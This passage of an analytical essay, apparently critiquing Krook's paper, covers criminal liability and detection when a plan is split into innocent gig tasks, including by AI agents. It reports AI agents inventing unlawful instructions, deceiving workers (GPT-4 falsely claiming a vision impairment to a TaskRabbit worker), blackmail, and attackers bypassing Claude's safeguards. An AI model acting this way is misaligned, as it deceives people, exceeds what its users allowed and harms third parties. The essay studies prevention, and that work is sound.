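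The photographer did help, though, and in England anyone who intentionally assists or encourages a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Lawyers call the helper an accessory and the person who commits the crime the principal. The help can be very slight. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that a husband could be an accessory to murder for saying "oh goody" to a man who planned to kill his wife. A photograph of the street is more useful than that, so only ignorance protects the photographer. Under *Johnson v Youden* (1950), an accessory must know the essential facts that make the other person's act a crime.

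Splitting the plan therefore protects the strangers from liability, but not the burglar, who broke into the house himself. It is less clear who committed the crime when an unwitting worker carries out the last step and the initiator never goes near the victim.

### Innocent agents

English judges decided a similar case, *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, in 1573. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, meaning to kill her. She did not know about the poison and gave the apple to their daughter, who ate it and died. The judges held that Saunders had murdered the child and that his wife was innocent. Archer, who had advised Saunders to use poison, was not an accessory to the girl's murder because he had agreed only to the wife's death. Dalton's *The Country Justice*, a handbook for magistrates, still used the case as an example of murder by poison in its 1690 edition.

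The same rule applies when someone plans to use another person to kill, which Saunders had not done. If someone sends a bomb with a courier who thinks the parcel is a birthday present, the courier is an innocent agent. The sender is guilty of murder as the principal, as if he had delivered the bomb himself. Young children and people who are legally insane can also be innocent agents.

The rule should also apply when two innocent people each do half of the act. In *The Naked Sun*, Leebig has one robot poison a drink and another serve it. If he had used two unwitting servants instead, neither would have been guilty of murder. A court could still hold Leebig responsible for both acts, because he caused them and intended the death.

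Krook also calls workers innocent agents when each runs one lawful errand before a terrorist attack. Strictly, the term covers only people who carry out the forbidden act itself, and an errand such as buying a ticket to a sports event is not part of any crime. The workers are not guilty whether or not the term fits them. But if every errand is lawful, the initiator has not yet committed a crime through anyone, which can matter if the police discover the plan early.

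#### *Cogan and Leak*

In the best-known modern case, a rape case from 1975, Leak persuaded his drinking companion, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, Cogan was convicted at trial because his belief that she consented was unreasonable, and Leak was convicted of aiding and abetting him. But the House of Lords had recently ruled in *R v Morgan* that a man who honestly believed a woman consented was not guilty, even if his belief was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction.

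The court cleared Cogan but upheld Leak's conviction. According to *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the judges thought Cogan's innocence irrelevant because Leak "was using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose". The House of Lords dismissed a petition to appeal, according to *R v Cogan*, an entry in ICLR's index of law reports. The case is most useful for showing that an initiator can remain guilty after a court has cleared the person who did the act. Krook obscures this by wrongly stating that Cogan was never charged.

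Lawyers still disagree about why Leak was guilty. The Court of Appeal said that he could have been convicted as the principal, but the law at the time did not treat a husband who forced sex on his wife as a rapist, so it is odd to say that he committed rape through somebody else. Bigamy raises a similar problem. If a bachelor tricks a married woman into believing that her husband is dead and then marries her, she is innocent, and he cannot commit bigamy himself because he has no other wife. Murder and theft do not raise this problem because anyone can commit them.

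Cogan would probably lose his appeal today, because since 2003 English law has required a belief in consent to be reasonable. So how well ignorance protects a worker depends on the crime. It is a good defence when the prosecution must prove knowledge or intent, and a weaker one when unreasonable behaviour is enough to convict. For a few offences it is no defence. If someone secretly adds alcohol to a friend's drink and the friend then drives home, the friend can be guilty of drink-driving, and the person who added the alcohol can be guilty of causing it.

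#### The American and German rules

In American federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) avoids some of these puzzles. Anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a crime when done by that person "or another". The words "or another" cover an initiator who, like the bachelor, could not have committed the crime alone. The statute applies only to federal offences, but many states have similar rules.

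Section 25 of the German Criminal Code punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits a crime personally or "through another". German courts ask who controlled what happened. Usually the person behind the scenes has control because the person who carries out the act is ignorant or under pressure, but the courts have also applied the rule when that person knew what they were doing. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice held that members of East Germany's National Defence Council had killed people at the border through the guards who shot them, although the guards were guilty too, because the council members controlled an organisation that would reliably carry out their orders.

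If the initiator wanted the crime, these rules should apply in much the same way when an AI agent hires the workers. The agent is not a person in law, so a court can treat it as a tool the initiator used to direct innocent people, like the timer on a bomb.

### Workers who suspect

Many workers suspect the purpose but do not know it. Courts in England and the United States treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but merely failing to ask does not count as wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The case was about a patent, but the court took the test from criminal law.

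A courier who accepts $2,000 to take a sealed suitcase across a border, guesses that it contains drugs and asks the employer not to tell him meets both conditions for wilful blindness. Someone who accepts $15 to take a sealed parcel across town meets neither, because couriers do not normally ask what is in a parcel. A careless person who never became suspicious is not wilfully blind, even if the truth looks obvious afterwards.

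Someone who knows what kind of crime they are helping with can still be liable without knowing the details. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R v Jogee* (2016) that an accessory may intend to help with any of a range of crimes, one of which then takes place. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a car to a pub, knowing that the people in the car planned a violent attack but not what form it would take. They threw a bomb, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction. Someone who burns a vehicle for an anonymous paymaster is in an even weaker legal position, because not knowing who benefits is no defence to arson.

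For some crimes, suspicion is enough for guilt. In England, a person who moves stolen money can be guilty of money laundering if they suspected it came from crime, whether or not they avoided finding out. This makes it much easier to convict a money mule than a stranger who watched a house.

### Why conspiracy usually fails

Prosecutors often charge members of a group with conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime. They can bring this charge before anyone carries out the plan, because the agreement is itself the offence. Krook gives the example of *R v Jackson* (1985), in which men agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if he was convicted of burglary, hoping to get him a lighter sentence. Their agreement was a conspiracy even though the plan depended on the verdict.

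The burglar's three agreements with the strangers cover only lawful errands. If he worked out the plan with an AI agent, he still has no fellow conspirator, because a conspiracy needs at least two people.

The strangers' ignorance could be a serious problem for the police if they discover the errands three days before the break-in is due. If all three strangers had known about the plan and agreed to help, the police could arrest them and the burglar for conspiracy, but there is no conspiracy if the strangers know nothing. There is probably no attempted burglary either, because English law requires an act that is more than merely preparatory, and the burglar has only paid people to look at a street and deliver leaflets.

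The Serious Crime Act 2007 does not fill this gap. It created offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which apply whether or not the crime takes place, according to vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law*, but the errands that the burglar encouraged are not crimes. Parliament has made it an offence to prepare for some especially dangerous crimes, including terrorism, so the police can act sooner when someone splits up the work for a bombing than for a burglary.

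The Act makes it easier to convict workers who know the plan. A worker who knowingly helps with a bank robbery can now be guilty even if the robber changes his mind. Under the older common law, the worker was immune if the robbery never happened, unless the worker also encouraged it. Krook states this older rule as current law, taking it from a 2006 report that recommended changing it.

### The women in the Kim Jong-nam case

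The prosecution of the two women accused of killing Kim Jong-nam depended on whether they were conspirators or innocent agents. They denied knowing that the substance was poisonous. If they did not know, they committed the guilty act without a guilty mind.

In August 2018 the judge, Azmi Ariffin, ordered the two women to present a defence. He found that the prosecution had shown a common intention to kill, according to The Borneo Post's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018). A common intention makes each member of a group responsible for what the others do, so the judge could connect the women with four North Korean men who, he said, had "not lifted a finger on the deceased". He had found only a prima facie case, one strong enough to convict if the defence did not answer it. A murder conviction would have carried a mandatory death sentence.

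If the women had then convinced him that they thought it was a prank, they would have shared no intention to kill with the men. The men could still have conspired with each other, and under the innocent-agent rule, the men would also have killed Kim through the women. On the prosecution's account of what the men did, they were guilty of murder whether or not the women knew about the poison.

The planners could also have been guilty of murder if the women had known only part of the plan. In *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords said that a person who arranges a killing can be guilty of murder even if the person who carries it out is guilty only of manslaughter. An English court could therefore have convicted the planners of murder despite Doan Thi Huong's later guilty plea to causing injury, though a Malaysian court would have applied Malaysia's penal code.

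The trial ended before the judge had to decide what the women knew. Malaysiakini's *Court drops charge against Siti Aisyah for Jong-nam murder* (2019) reports that prosecutors gave no reason for withdrawing the charge against Siti Aisyah, and that the court ordered a discharge "not amounting to an acquittal", which leaves prosecutors free to charge her again. The four men escaped trial because they had left the country, and a stricter law on innocent agents would not have changed that.

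### Krook's five scenarios

Krook argues that AI agents create a much wider responsibility gap. Writing mainly about English law, Krook imagines five scenarios and considers whether the user, the AI agent, its developer or a human worker would be liable in each.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns a lawful request into a crime | No | No | No | If they knew |
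| The user sets out to commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, if negligent | If they knew |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Several users instruct the agent | If they intended it | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Many agents instruct each other | If they intended it | No | Very unlikely | If they knew |

Of 20 outcomes, Krook counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* repeats these totals. But the answers in Krook's paper are one "yes", eight conditional, eight "no", two "unlikely" and one "very unlikely". These match the totals only if "unlikely" counts as conditional and "very unlikely" counts as no liability, and Krook does not explain in the paper why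 they should.

Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agent itself, which current law cannot convict of anything. If the agent is excluded for that reason, four of the remaining 15 outcomes have no liability.

Even that figure is a poor measure of how often crimes go unpunished. In an ordinary burglary, the shopkeeper who sold the crowbar, the taxi driver who took the burglar home and the neighbour who gave him directions may all be innocent. Three of the four people involved are then not liable, but there is no gap in liability, because the burglar is liable. Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle (the paper says Buckingham Palace) with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. A chatbot had encouraged him. The chatbot could not be convicted, but Chail received a nine-year sentence, which began in a secure psychiatric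 hospital.

If the workers know nothing but a user intended the crime, at least that user is guilty. This can happen in every scenario except the one in which the agent acts on a lawful request, where by definition the user did not intend a crime. A user whom nobody can identify is also guilty, just as a murderer whom the police never find is still guilty of murder, although Krook puts "no" for that user. In the scenarios with several users or many agents, perhaps nobody is liable if none of the users intended or expected a crime.

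#### When the agent commits a different crime

The resulting crime may also differ from the one the user asked for. Krook thinks the user is generally responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible result. Krook takes this test from *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985), which the UK Supreme Court rejected in *Jogee*.

In 2011, Ameen Jogee stood outside a house with a bottle, shouting at his friend Mohammed Hirsi to do something to a man inside. Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and stabbed the man to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part in the attack and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause serious harm. The UK Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove that Jogee intended to assist or encourage the crime. Foresight was evidence of that intention, and sometimes strong evidence, but it was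 not enough by itself. The court set aside his murder conviction but said he was unquestionably guilty of at least manslaughter.

A user who tells an agent to steal customer records, and realises that it might also blackmail somebody, is therefore not automatically guilty of blackmail. A jury could infer that the user intended the blackmail if it became necessary, or decide that they hoped the agent would not go that far. The correction slightly widens Krook's gap, because foresight alone no longer makes the user guilty of the second crime. *Jogee* is also an imperfect comparison, because it concerns people who help another person commit a crime, and an AI agent is not a person. A court might therefore ask only what the user personally intended or risked.

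### How large is the responsibility gap?

The main objection to Krook's argument is that anyone who intended the harm can already be held liable under existing law. On this view, the gap is limited to harms that no human intended and cases where nobody can find the initiator.

A JURIST article describes a hypothetical person who tells an agent to "find out everything you can about this person's daily routine". The agent pays one worker to note when the target leaves a building, another to photograph a second address and a third to see which car is parked at a third address overnight. The article asks whom a prosecutor could hold responsible, and suggests that it may not be the agent, any of the workers or the platform. If the surveillance amounts to stalking, or is preparation for an attack that then takes place, the obvious answer is the person who gave the instruction, because that person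 wanted the results and is the only human who received all of them. The prosecution may struggle to find enough evidence to prove this, but that difficulty does not change who is liable.

When the initiator cannot be found, the problem is also one of evidence. Making more conduct criminal would not help the police identify an anonymous user, and it might tempt them to charge someone they can find instead. Krook warns that if a worker is the only person the police can identify, they may have a strong incentive to find a way to hold that worker responsible.

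Criminal law has a gap when nobody intended the harm. JURIST points out that an agent with a broad goal can write an unlawful instruction that its user never saw and could not have predicted. For example, a user might ask only for information about a target, and the agent might pay someone to break into the target's car and read the satnav. The worker is guilty if they knew they had no right to enter the car. If the agent falsely said that the car belonged to the customer, perhaps nobody is guilty.

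This gap is smaller for crimes that do not require intent. Recklessness, which means taking a risk that one knows to be unreasonable, is enough for crimes such as criminal damage. A user who has seen an agent break the law and then gives it the same goal and a larger budget may well be reckless. Krook expects the gap to shrink as the dangers of agents become common knowledge and users find it harder to say they could not have foreseen a crime.

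Krook argues that leaving these harms unpunished is unjust to the victims and removes the deterrent. The deterrence argument is doubtful where the user could not have foreseen the harm, because the threat of punishment does not help people avoid what they cannot predict. Under existing law, people can suffer serious harm without anyone having committed a crime, as when a well-maintained machine fails. The victim may still be entitled to compensation, which does not usually depend on the defendant having had a guilty mind.

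No case of an AI agent running a split plan has been confirmed, so nobody knows how a court would decide one. A January 2026 ruling described by JURIST concerns platform workers' employment rights. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, and an appeals court in Amsterdam later reached the opposite conclusion. Such rulings can settle who owes a worker money, but they don't determine who is guilty if the task was part of a crime.

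### Proposed reforms

#### Strict liability for users and workers

Under strict liability, the prosecution does not have to prove a guilty mind. Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and compares a user to the keeper of a dangerous animal. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger must pay for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. If the animal does not belong to a dangerous species, the keeper is usually liable only if they knew it was dangerous. Krook concedes that this knowledge test would not cover a user whose agent had never misbehaved before.

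The Act makes keepers pay compensation without making them criminals. This seems a better model for users than a new crime. A user who profits from an agent can reasonably bear some of the cost when it harms a stranger, and can buy insurance. Imprisoning the user for unforeseeable harm is much harder to defend.

Strict criminal liability for workers seems a bad idea. It would make them guilty of a crime that somebody else tricked them into committing, like the driver whose friend spiked the drink. It would also discourage them from going to the police, and unwitting workers are among the best witnesses against an initiator. When discussing workers, Krook suggests a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, such as by checking before accepting a huge transfer of money, and does not defend strict liability.

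A duty of care is fairer, and the money example supports it, because most people can see that something is wrong when a stranger wants to use their bank account. But such a duty would do little to stop a well-split plan, because a careful worker would find nothing suspicious. Workers also often can't tell that they are dealing with an AI agent.

#### Offences of bypassing safeguards

Krook also considers making it a crime to get around an AI model's safeguards. Such a law would give the safeguards legal backing, but could also punish researchers who test them. Requiring proof that the user meant to commit a crime would protect most researchers.

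A further offence would add little if the user went on to commit the crime. Help Net Security reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and used it to attack roughly 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. The attackers were already breaking laws against hacking, so one more offence would hardly have deterred them.

The offence would be more useful against a plan that the police discovered early. If the burglar had bypassed an agent's safeguards to plan his break-in, the police could charge him on Tuesday without having to prove a conspiracy or an attempt. The offence would not help if he had used a model with no safeguards or divided the work himself.

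#### Duties on developers

A developer can test an agent before release and change how it behaves, which neither a worker nor most users can do. But it is hard to hold a company criminally liable when thousands of people contribute to a product and nobody intends the harm. In England, prosecutors have traditionally had to show that a very senior person in the company had the guilty mind.

Krook recommends an Australian approach called systems intentionality, which looks for a company's state of mind in its policies and practices. The High Court of Australia used similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a consumer case about a college that had removed checks protecting people from enrolling without understanding what they were signing up for. By analogy, a court could infer recklessness from a developer's decision to drop a safety test that had been finding problems.

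Krook would go further and impose strict liability for risks to society as a whole, as the law does when dangerous chemicals escape into a river. This would give developers a strong reason to be careful, but Krook acknowledges that, despite years of research, developers still cannot stop every attempt to bypass safeguards. A developer could argue that a user who bypassed the safeguards was the real cause of the harm. Krook would accept this defence only if the attempt was sophisticated, since otherwise companies with weak safeguards would benefit from it most.

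A duty to take specific precautions seems more workable than liability for every crime. For example, the law could require developers to test whether their agents will hire people for obviously harmful plans, and punish those that skip the test or hide the results. Developers could then know in advance whether they were obeying the law.

#### Legal personhood for AI

If an AI agent were a legal person, a court could in principle convict it. Companies are already legal persons. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described in 1986 a company that gradually replaced all its people with machines and was still legally a company.

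Krook rejects convicting an agent because there is no sensible way to punish it. If a court banned one copy, its user could open a new chat and start again. Banning the whole model would also stop the many copies that had done nothing wrong. A fine would punish the agent only if it owned property. Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed grouping agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could hold money and would be tied to an identified human. This would give victims somebody to sue, but a user who put very little money into the corporation could use it to avoid liability. Convicting the agent should therefore never replace the liability of the person who directed it.

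#### AI built to follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law, even when users tell them to. Krook treats this as a limited form of legal personhood, but an agent can have a built-in duty to obey the law without having rights or standing trial. The developer could be responsible for building in the duty, and the user for running only agents that have it.

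Requiring agents to follow the law is a promising answer to harms that no human intended. An agent told to make money would have to reject a pyramid scheme because it was illegal, even if the user had not forbidden it. The requirement would also work against a user who asked an agent to divide a harmful goal, but not against a user who divided the goal first and gave each part to a different agent. Like Asimov's robots, each agent could follow the law and still help with the crime, because it would not know what the others were doing.

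## How platforms, suppliers and police could detect a split plan

A moderator who reads task listings one at a time finds no reason to refuse one that belongs to a split plan, just as a law-abiding agent finds no reason to refuse a single part of a burglary. Somebody has to see several parts of the plan together to detect it.

### Why checking tasks one at a time fails

Suppose that one customer in a million on a micro-task platform has a harmful plan made up of five tasks, and that such a customer is ten times as likely as an honest one to post each task. A moderator who sees one of these tasks should raise the estimated odds that the customer is dangerous from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100,000, which is still far too low to justify blocking anyone.

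If the tasks are independent, meaning that an honest customer who posts one is no more likely than other honest customers to post the next, each additional task also multiplies the odds by ten. All five together raise the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

To put the same calculation in numbers of people, suppose ten out of ten million customers have a harmful plan and post all five tasks. Among the honest customers, one in ten posts any given task.

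| Tasks the moderator can see | Honest customers who match | Dangerous customers who match | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 9% |

Checking every customer in the first row would take about 83,000 hours at five minutes each, compared with about nine hours for the last row. A moderator who sees all five tasks can therefore take useful steps, such as asking the customer what the work is for. But the moderator would question ten honest customers for every dangerous one, and a 9% probability that a customer is dangerous is far too low to justify an arrest.

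These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If each task were only five times more likely to come from a dangerous customer, the final odds would be 1 to 320. At twenty times, they would be about 3 to 1, or 76%.

#### When the tasks are related

Honest customers often need several related tasks. An estate agent who wants photographs of a street may well want leaflets delivered there too. Suppose one honest customer in ten posts the first task, and half of those who have posted the tasks so far also post the next one. Then 62,500 honest customers match all five, and the odds fall from 1:10 to 1:6,250.

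Tasks can also be more suspicious when they share a target. An estate agent's tasks are normally spread over many houses, whereas all the burglar's concern one. If only one in a hundred of the honest customers in the last row of the table had requested all five tasks for a single house, that would leave one honest customer and ten dangerous ones, and the probability that a customer is dangerous would rise to 91%. A moderator therefore needs to know what the tasks have in common, as well as how many there are.

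#### When the tasks are on several platforms

If the burglar posts two tasks on one platform, two on another and one on a third, no platform can put the odds of a burglary above 1 in 10,000, because none has all the evidence. A supplier of sensitive goods faces the same problem when orders that look harmless separately would be alarming together. So does an AI developer when requests that each look reasonable add up to a harmful project.

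Checking single tasks works much better against common abuse. Caverlee cites a 2012 study of the two largest Chinese crowdsourcing sites, where about 90% of tasks paid people to fake popular support or manipulate websites. A moderator who rejected every task there without reading it would have been right about nine times out of ten. Simple rules did well on RentAHuman's listings partly because the abuse there was frequent and mostly open.

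### Linking one customer's tasks

A platform can link tasks most easily through the customer's account. On RentAHuman, customers could change their display names, but each account kept the same identifier, so Mehta and Deshkumar could tell that three names belonged to one poster. They also compared listing titles, found 55 groups of near-duplicates, and looked for web addresses that recurred in the descriptions.

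Software would probably detect split plans better by looking for requests that share an address, person or date than by comparing their wording. Comparing wording works well for bulk fraud, in which a customer orders the same thing repeatedly, but the parts of a split plan may have no wording in common. For example, a request to photograph a street and a request to deliver leaflets may have only the address in common. Looking for shared details would also flag harmless work, such as a festival hiring forty people for one field.

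Caverlee describes research that linked crowdsourcing tasks to the social media accounts of the people who did them. The researchers could separate professionals, casual workers and middlemen by their behaviour. This was possible because the work consisted of public posts, so the same method would not work for a photograph that a worker sends privately to a customer.

Caverlee also suggests letting groups of workers check tasks before they spread, and asks who would oversee those workers. A group that saw everything a customer had posted might well notice that five errands concerned one house. But an honest company would also have to show strangers its whole project, and it may have divided the work to prevent that.

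### Identity checks and identifiers for AI agents

Platforms have often examined workers more closely than the people who hire them. In 2008, Zittrain described LiveOps, a company that supplied home-based call-centre staff. It put about 2,000 applicants a week through hours of automated tests, and roughly 40 reached an interview. Platforms might reasonably run some checks on customers too, if those customers can send someone to a stranger's street.

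An identity check would help to connect accounts held by the same person and give the police a lead after a crime. It might also deter an initiator who was counting on anonymity. But it would not reveal the person's purpose. Anthony Curcio, the robber in Monroe, was a former estate agent, and his real name on an advertisement for landscapers would not have alarmed anyone.

Checks also burden honest customers. A platform that collects identity documents has to keep them safe, and RentAHuman left its internal data publicly accessible. Some people have good reasons to hire help anonymously, such as someone arranging to leave a violent partner. A platform could reduce this burden by checking only customers who want work done at a particular place or about a particular person. A customer ordering a translation, for example, would not have to show a passport.

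For AI agents, Mehta and Deshkumar recommend accurate labels that show whether a listing came from a person using the website or through a channel built for software. RentAHuman could already have done much of this, because its server gave accounts different kinds of identifiers depending on how they connected. Yet the site's data described nearly all posters as "human". Such labels would miss agents that use the ordinary website, and they would not show who was responsible for an agent or what that person wanted.

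An identifier would be more useful if it stayed with the agent and could be traced to an accountable person or company. Several platforms could then recognise the same agent, and a worker with doubts would have somebody to contact. Such identifiers would probably work best for companies that already use agents openly, such as Andon Labs. Someone with a harmful plan would avoid registering their agent, so platforms would have to decide whether to turn away all unregistered agents, including harmless ones.

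Mehta and Deshkumar also propose limits on how fast an agent can post, and human approval for listings that exceed a threshold for price, number of workers or type of task. These measures would slow an agent ordering a hundred fake accounts, but a ten-dollar request for one photograph would be under any sensible threshold. Approval would help against a split plan only if the approver also saw the agent's earlier tasks.

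### Sharing warnings between platforms

Police forces have begun to pool information about violence ordered online. In April 2025, Europol and 11 European countries set up a taskforce called Grimm to counter "violence as a service", in which criminals recruit others online to carry out attacks (Euronews, 2026). According to eucrim's *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, a priority is to work with technology companies to detect and prevent recruitment on social media.

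The taskforce recorded 280 arrests in its first year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’*. Investigators also identified more than 14,000 accounts and 1,417 people. If those accounts all belonged to those people, each person had about ten on average, and anyone reviewing a single account would see only part of that person's activity.

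Finding people who order shootings is easier than finding a split plan, because a single message can reveal the crime. Platforms that wanted to catch the burglar would have to share information about customers who had done nothing visibly wrong. A platform that saw two of the five tasks would be passing on names that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the burglar's. If other platforms treated each warning as proof, thousands of honest customers could lose access to every site, perhaps without learning why.

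A better arrangement would be to share the warning but leave the decision to whoever can see all the tasks. Every important platform would still have to take part. In the Kyiv Independent article *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them*, nearly all the cases of recruited teenagers began on Telegram. Mykola Kniazhytskyi, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told the publication that, as far as the public knew, Telegram did not answer his government's requests.

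### Following the money

Payments can connect tasks that have no other visible link. If the burglar hires three people on three websites but pays them all from one account, the payment company may be the only business that can see all three. It would see a ten-dollar payment to the photographer, but usually not the address in the photograph. Honest micro-task customers also routinely make small payments to strangers.

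The German government told parliament in a written answer, *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), that foreign intelligence services usually pay their casual recruits in cryptocurrency or through online payment services. No single bank is therefore likely to see the whole pattern. A payment company could flag every customer who pays several strangers in the same town, but it would mostly flag people paying for house repairs.

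Parents may notice the money sooner than a payment company would, because they know what is normal for their child. Ukraine's ombudsman and investigative journalists found that more than 80% of the minors who worked for Russian recruiters did so for money, according to InternetUA's *РФ полює на українських підлітків у Telegram* (2026). The article advises parents to look out for unexplained cash, expensive belongings and new online acquaintances.

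### Warning likely recruits

Governments have also tried to warn people before recruiters reach them. Most of these campaigns concern Russian sabotage, and many of the people they address would know the work was wrong. In Ukraine, most of those detained for such work acted knowingly, though some had been deceived, according to The New Times' *FT* (2025), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. But recruiters often start with an errand that looks harmless, so the warnings have to cover such errands too.

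#### Ukraine's chatbot

In December 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) launched a chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man", where people can report attempts to recruit them. It had received more than 1,300 reports by the time of an early SSU announcement, more than 5,000 by April 2025, and more than 10,000 by the time of a later SSU announcement.

The chatbot asks for the recruiter's phone number or nickname, the app they used and the target they proposed. Several reports that name the same recruiter could expose a split plan by showing what the requests have in common. The chatbot reaches people on every platform without needing the platforms' cooperation.

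It is hard to say how many attacks people have prevented by reporting recruiters. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) credits the chatbot with helping to detain more than 600 people over 18 months, but it had existed for only about four of those months, so it cannot have contributed to all the arrests. The rise in reports could mean that more people were reporting recruiters or that recruiters were approaching more people.

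Vasyl Bohdan, who heads the police department that works with young people, told the Kyiv Independent that successful recruitment of children had fallen "exponentially" over the past year, and that young people had told the police about ongoing recruitment in 74 cases. His officers visit classrooms and summer camps, and the boxer Oleksandr Usyk has spoken to pupils. Bohdan is well placed to know, but he was judging his own campaign, and nobody has compared areas that did and did not receive the talks.

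Recruiters have meanwhile changed their cover stories. The SSU's 2026 announcement *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* warns that they pose as employers, volunteers or police officers, or make contact through dating sites. It asks people to report strangers who offer easy money or want them to deliver an unknown parcel, photograph a building or buy certain materials from a construction store. This list makes more sense in a country where a photograph may guide a missile. It would be of little use to someone browsing an ordinary micro-task platform in peacetime, because honest customers also pay for most of these errands.

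#### Germany and Britain

In September 2025 the BKA (2025), Germany's federal criminal police, joined three intelligence services in a campaign called "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!", or "Don't become a disposable agent!". It urges social media users to refuse recruiters and report them. Eight months later, members of parliament asked how well the campaign had worked, and the government replied that it had achieved its aim by attracting public attention.

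A campaign can attract attention much more easily than it can reduce recruitment. The government would not say how many recruitment attempts it knew of, and federal prosecutors do not record which suspects were disposable agents. Without those figures, nobody outside the security services can tell whether this campaign reduced recruitment.

According to the same answer, users cannot tell at first glance whether an account belongs to a foreign intelligence service, but an average user may well be able to guess from the tasks. This is true of a request to film a barracks, but less so of a well-split plan, in which the initiator has chosen each task so that an average user will not guess.

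The UK Home Office's *Proxies partner pack* (2026) is for people whose work brings them into contact with possible recruits. It says that a foreign state may ask for something as small as a picture of a building, and quotes the head of MI5: "If you are a proxy, you are disposable." According to V2 Radio's *Teens being arrested over hostile states using proxies on UK soil* (2026), the head of Counter Terrorism Policing said in July 2026 that national security investigations had risen by 50% since the end of 2025. The number might have risen further without the warnings, and better reporting leads to more investigations, so the rise does not show that the warnings failed.

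The British pack emphasises long prison sentences and warns that someone can commit an offence by accepting payment that they "ought reasonably to have known" came from a foreign intelligence service. That may stop people who are tempted by the money, but it could also frighten a worker who has already run an errand and only now suspects what it was for. For finding a split plan, it is better to tell people what Bohdan's officers tell children, that it is never too late to go to the police and that doing so counts in their favour.

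#### Have such warnings worked elsewhere?

The best measurements come from a different crime, the use of services that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. From late 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when young men searched for these services and explained that the attacks are illegal. The University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure at keeping young users from getting involved* reports that the advertisements seemed to sharply reduce the number of newcomers, while arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks.

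A later and larger study, Moneva and Leukfeldt's *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (2023), was less encouraging. They examined seven campaigns in six European countries, using records of about two million attacks to compare the change in attacks there with the change in six similar countries without campaigns. The results were mixed, and they concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term.

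The study could have missed a modest effect, because it counted attacks according to the victim's country. In one dataset that Moneva and Leukfeldt cite, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands, so Dutch advertisements could not have reached the people behind the rest. Even so, the British result now looks less certain than it did in 2019.

Neither study offers much evidence about unwitting workers. Someone who types "how do I DDoS" into Google reveals an interest in the crime, so the police know whom to warn. But a person who will unknowingly help a burglar searches for part-time work, as millions of others do. The police would have to warn all of them, though most would never meet a dishonest customer.

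Techdirt's *Criminalizing Teens' Google Searches Is Just How The UK's Anti-Cybercrime Programs Roll* (2021) criticises the use of search terms to target advertisements at people as young as 14. It also criticises a programme in which officers visit young people at home before they have done anything seriously illegal. A general warning on a job site is less intrusive because everyone sees it, without anyone having to be under suspicion.

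### Zittrain's remedies when the initiator lies

Zittrain proposed that people whose work serves a purpose they cannot see should be told whom it serves, be allowed to opt out, and be able to take their reputations from one platform to another. He hoped that disclosure would also help people decide which uses of their effort they found acceptable. These measures would have helped the gig workers at Appen, whose employer could have told them truthfully whom their work served.

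A burglar who has to state a purpose will invent one. Suppose nine out of ten honest customers explain their tasks, and every dishonest customer gives a false explanation. Explanations would be slightly more common among dishonest customers, so a worker who reads one has no reason to feel safer. Requiring explanations could even do harm if workers assumed the platform had checked them.

Disclosure is more useful when somebody can check what was disclosed. A call to the town might have exposed the invented clean-up in Monroe, but the TaskRabbit worker had no way to check GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment. A platform could require checkable details, such as a client's name or the address of a property listing, and verify a sample of them.

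Opting out has the same weakness. A worker who refuses all military work can avoid it only if military customers label their tasks honestly.

Zittrain wanted workers to have portable reputations, which they could show to competing platforms and employers. This measure does not rely on the initiator's honesty. A worker who can take years of good ratings elsewhere has less to lose by turning down an odd task or arguing with a customer. Portable reputations would make it easier to refuse a task but would not help reveal its hidden purpose.

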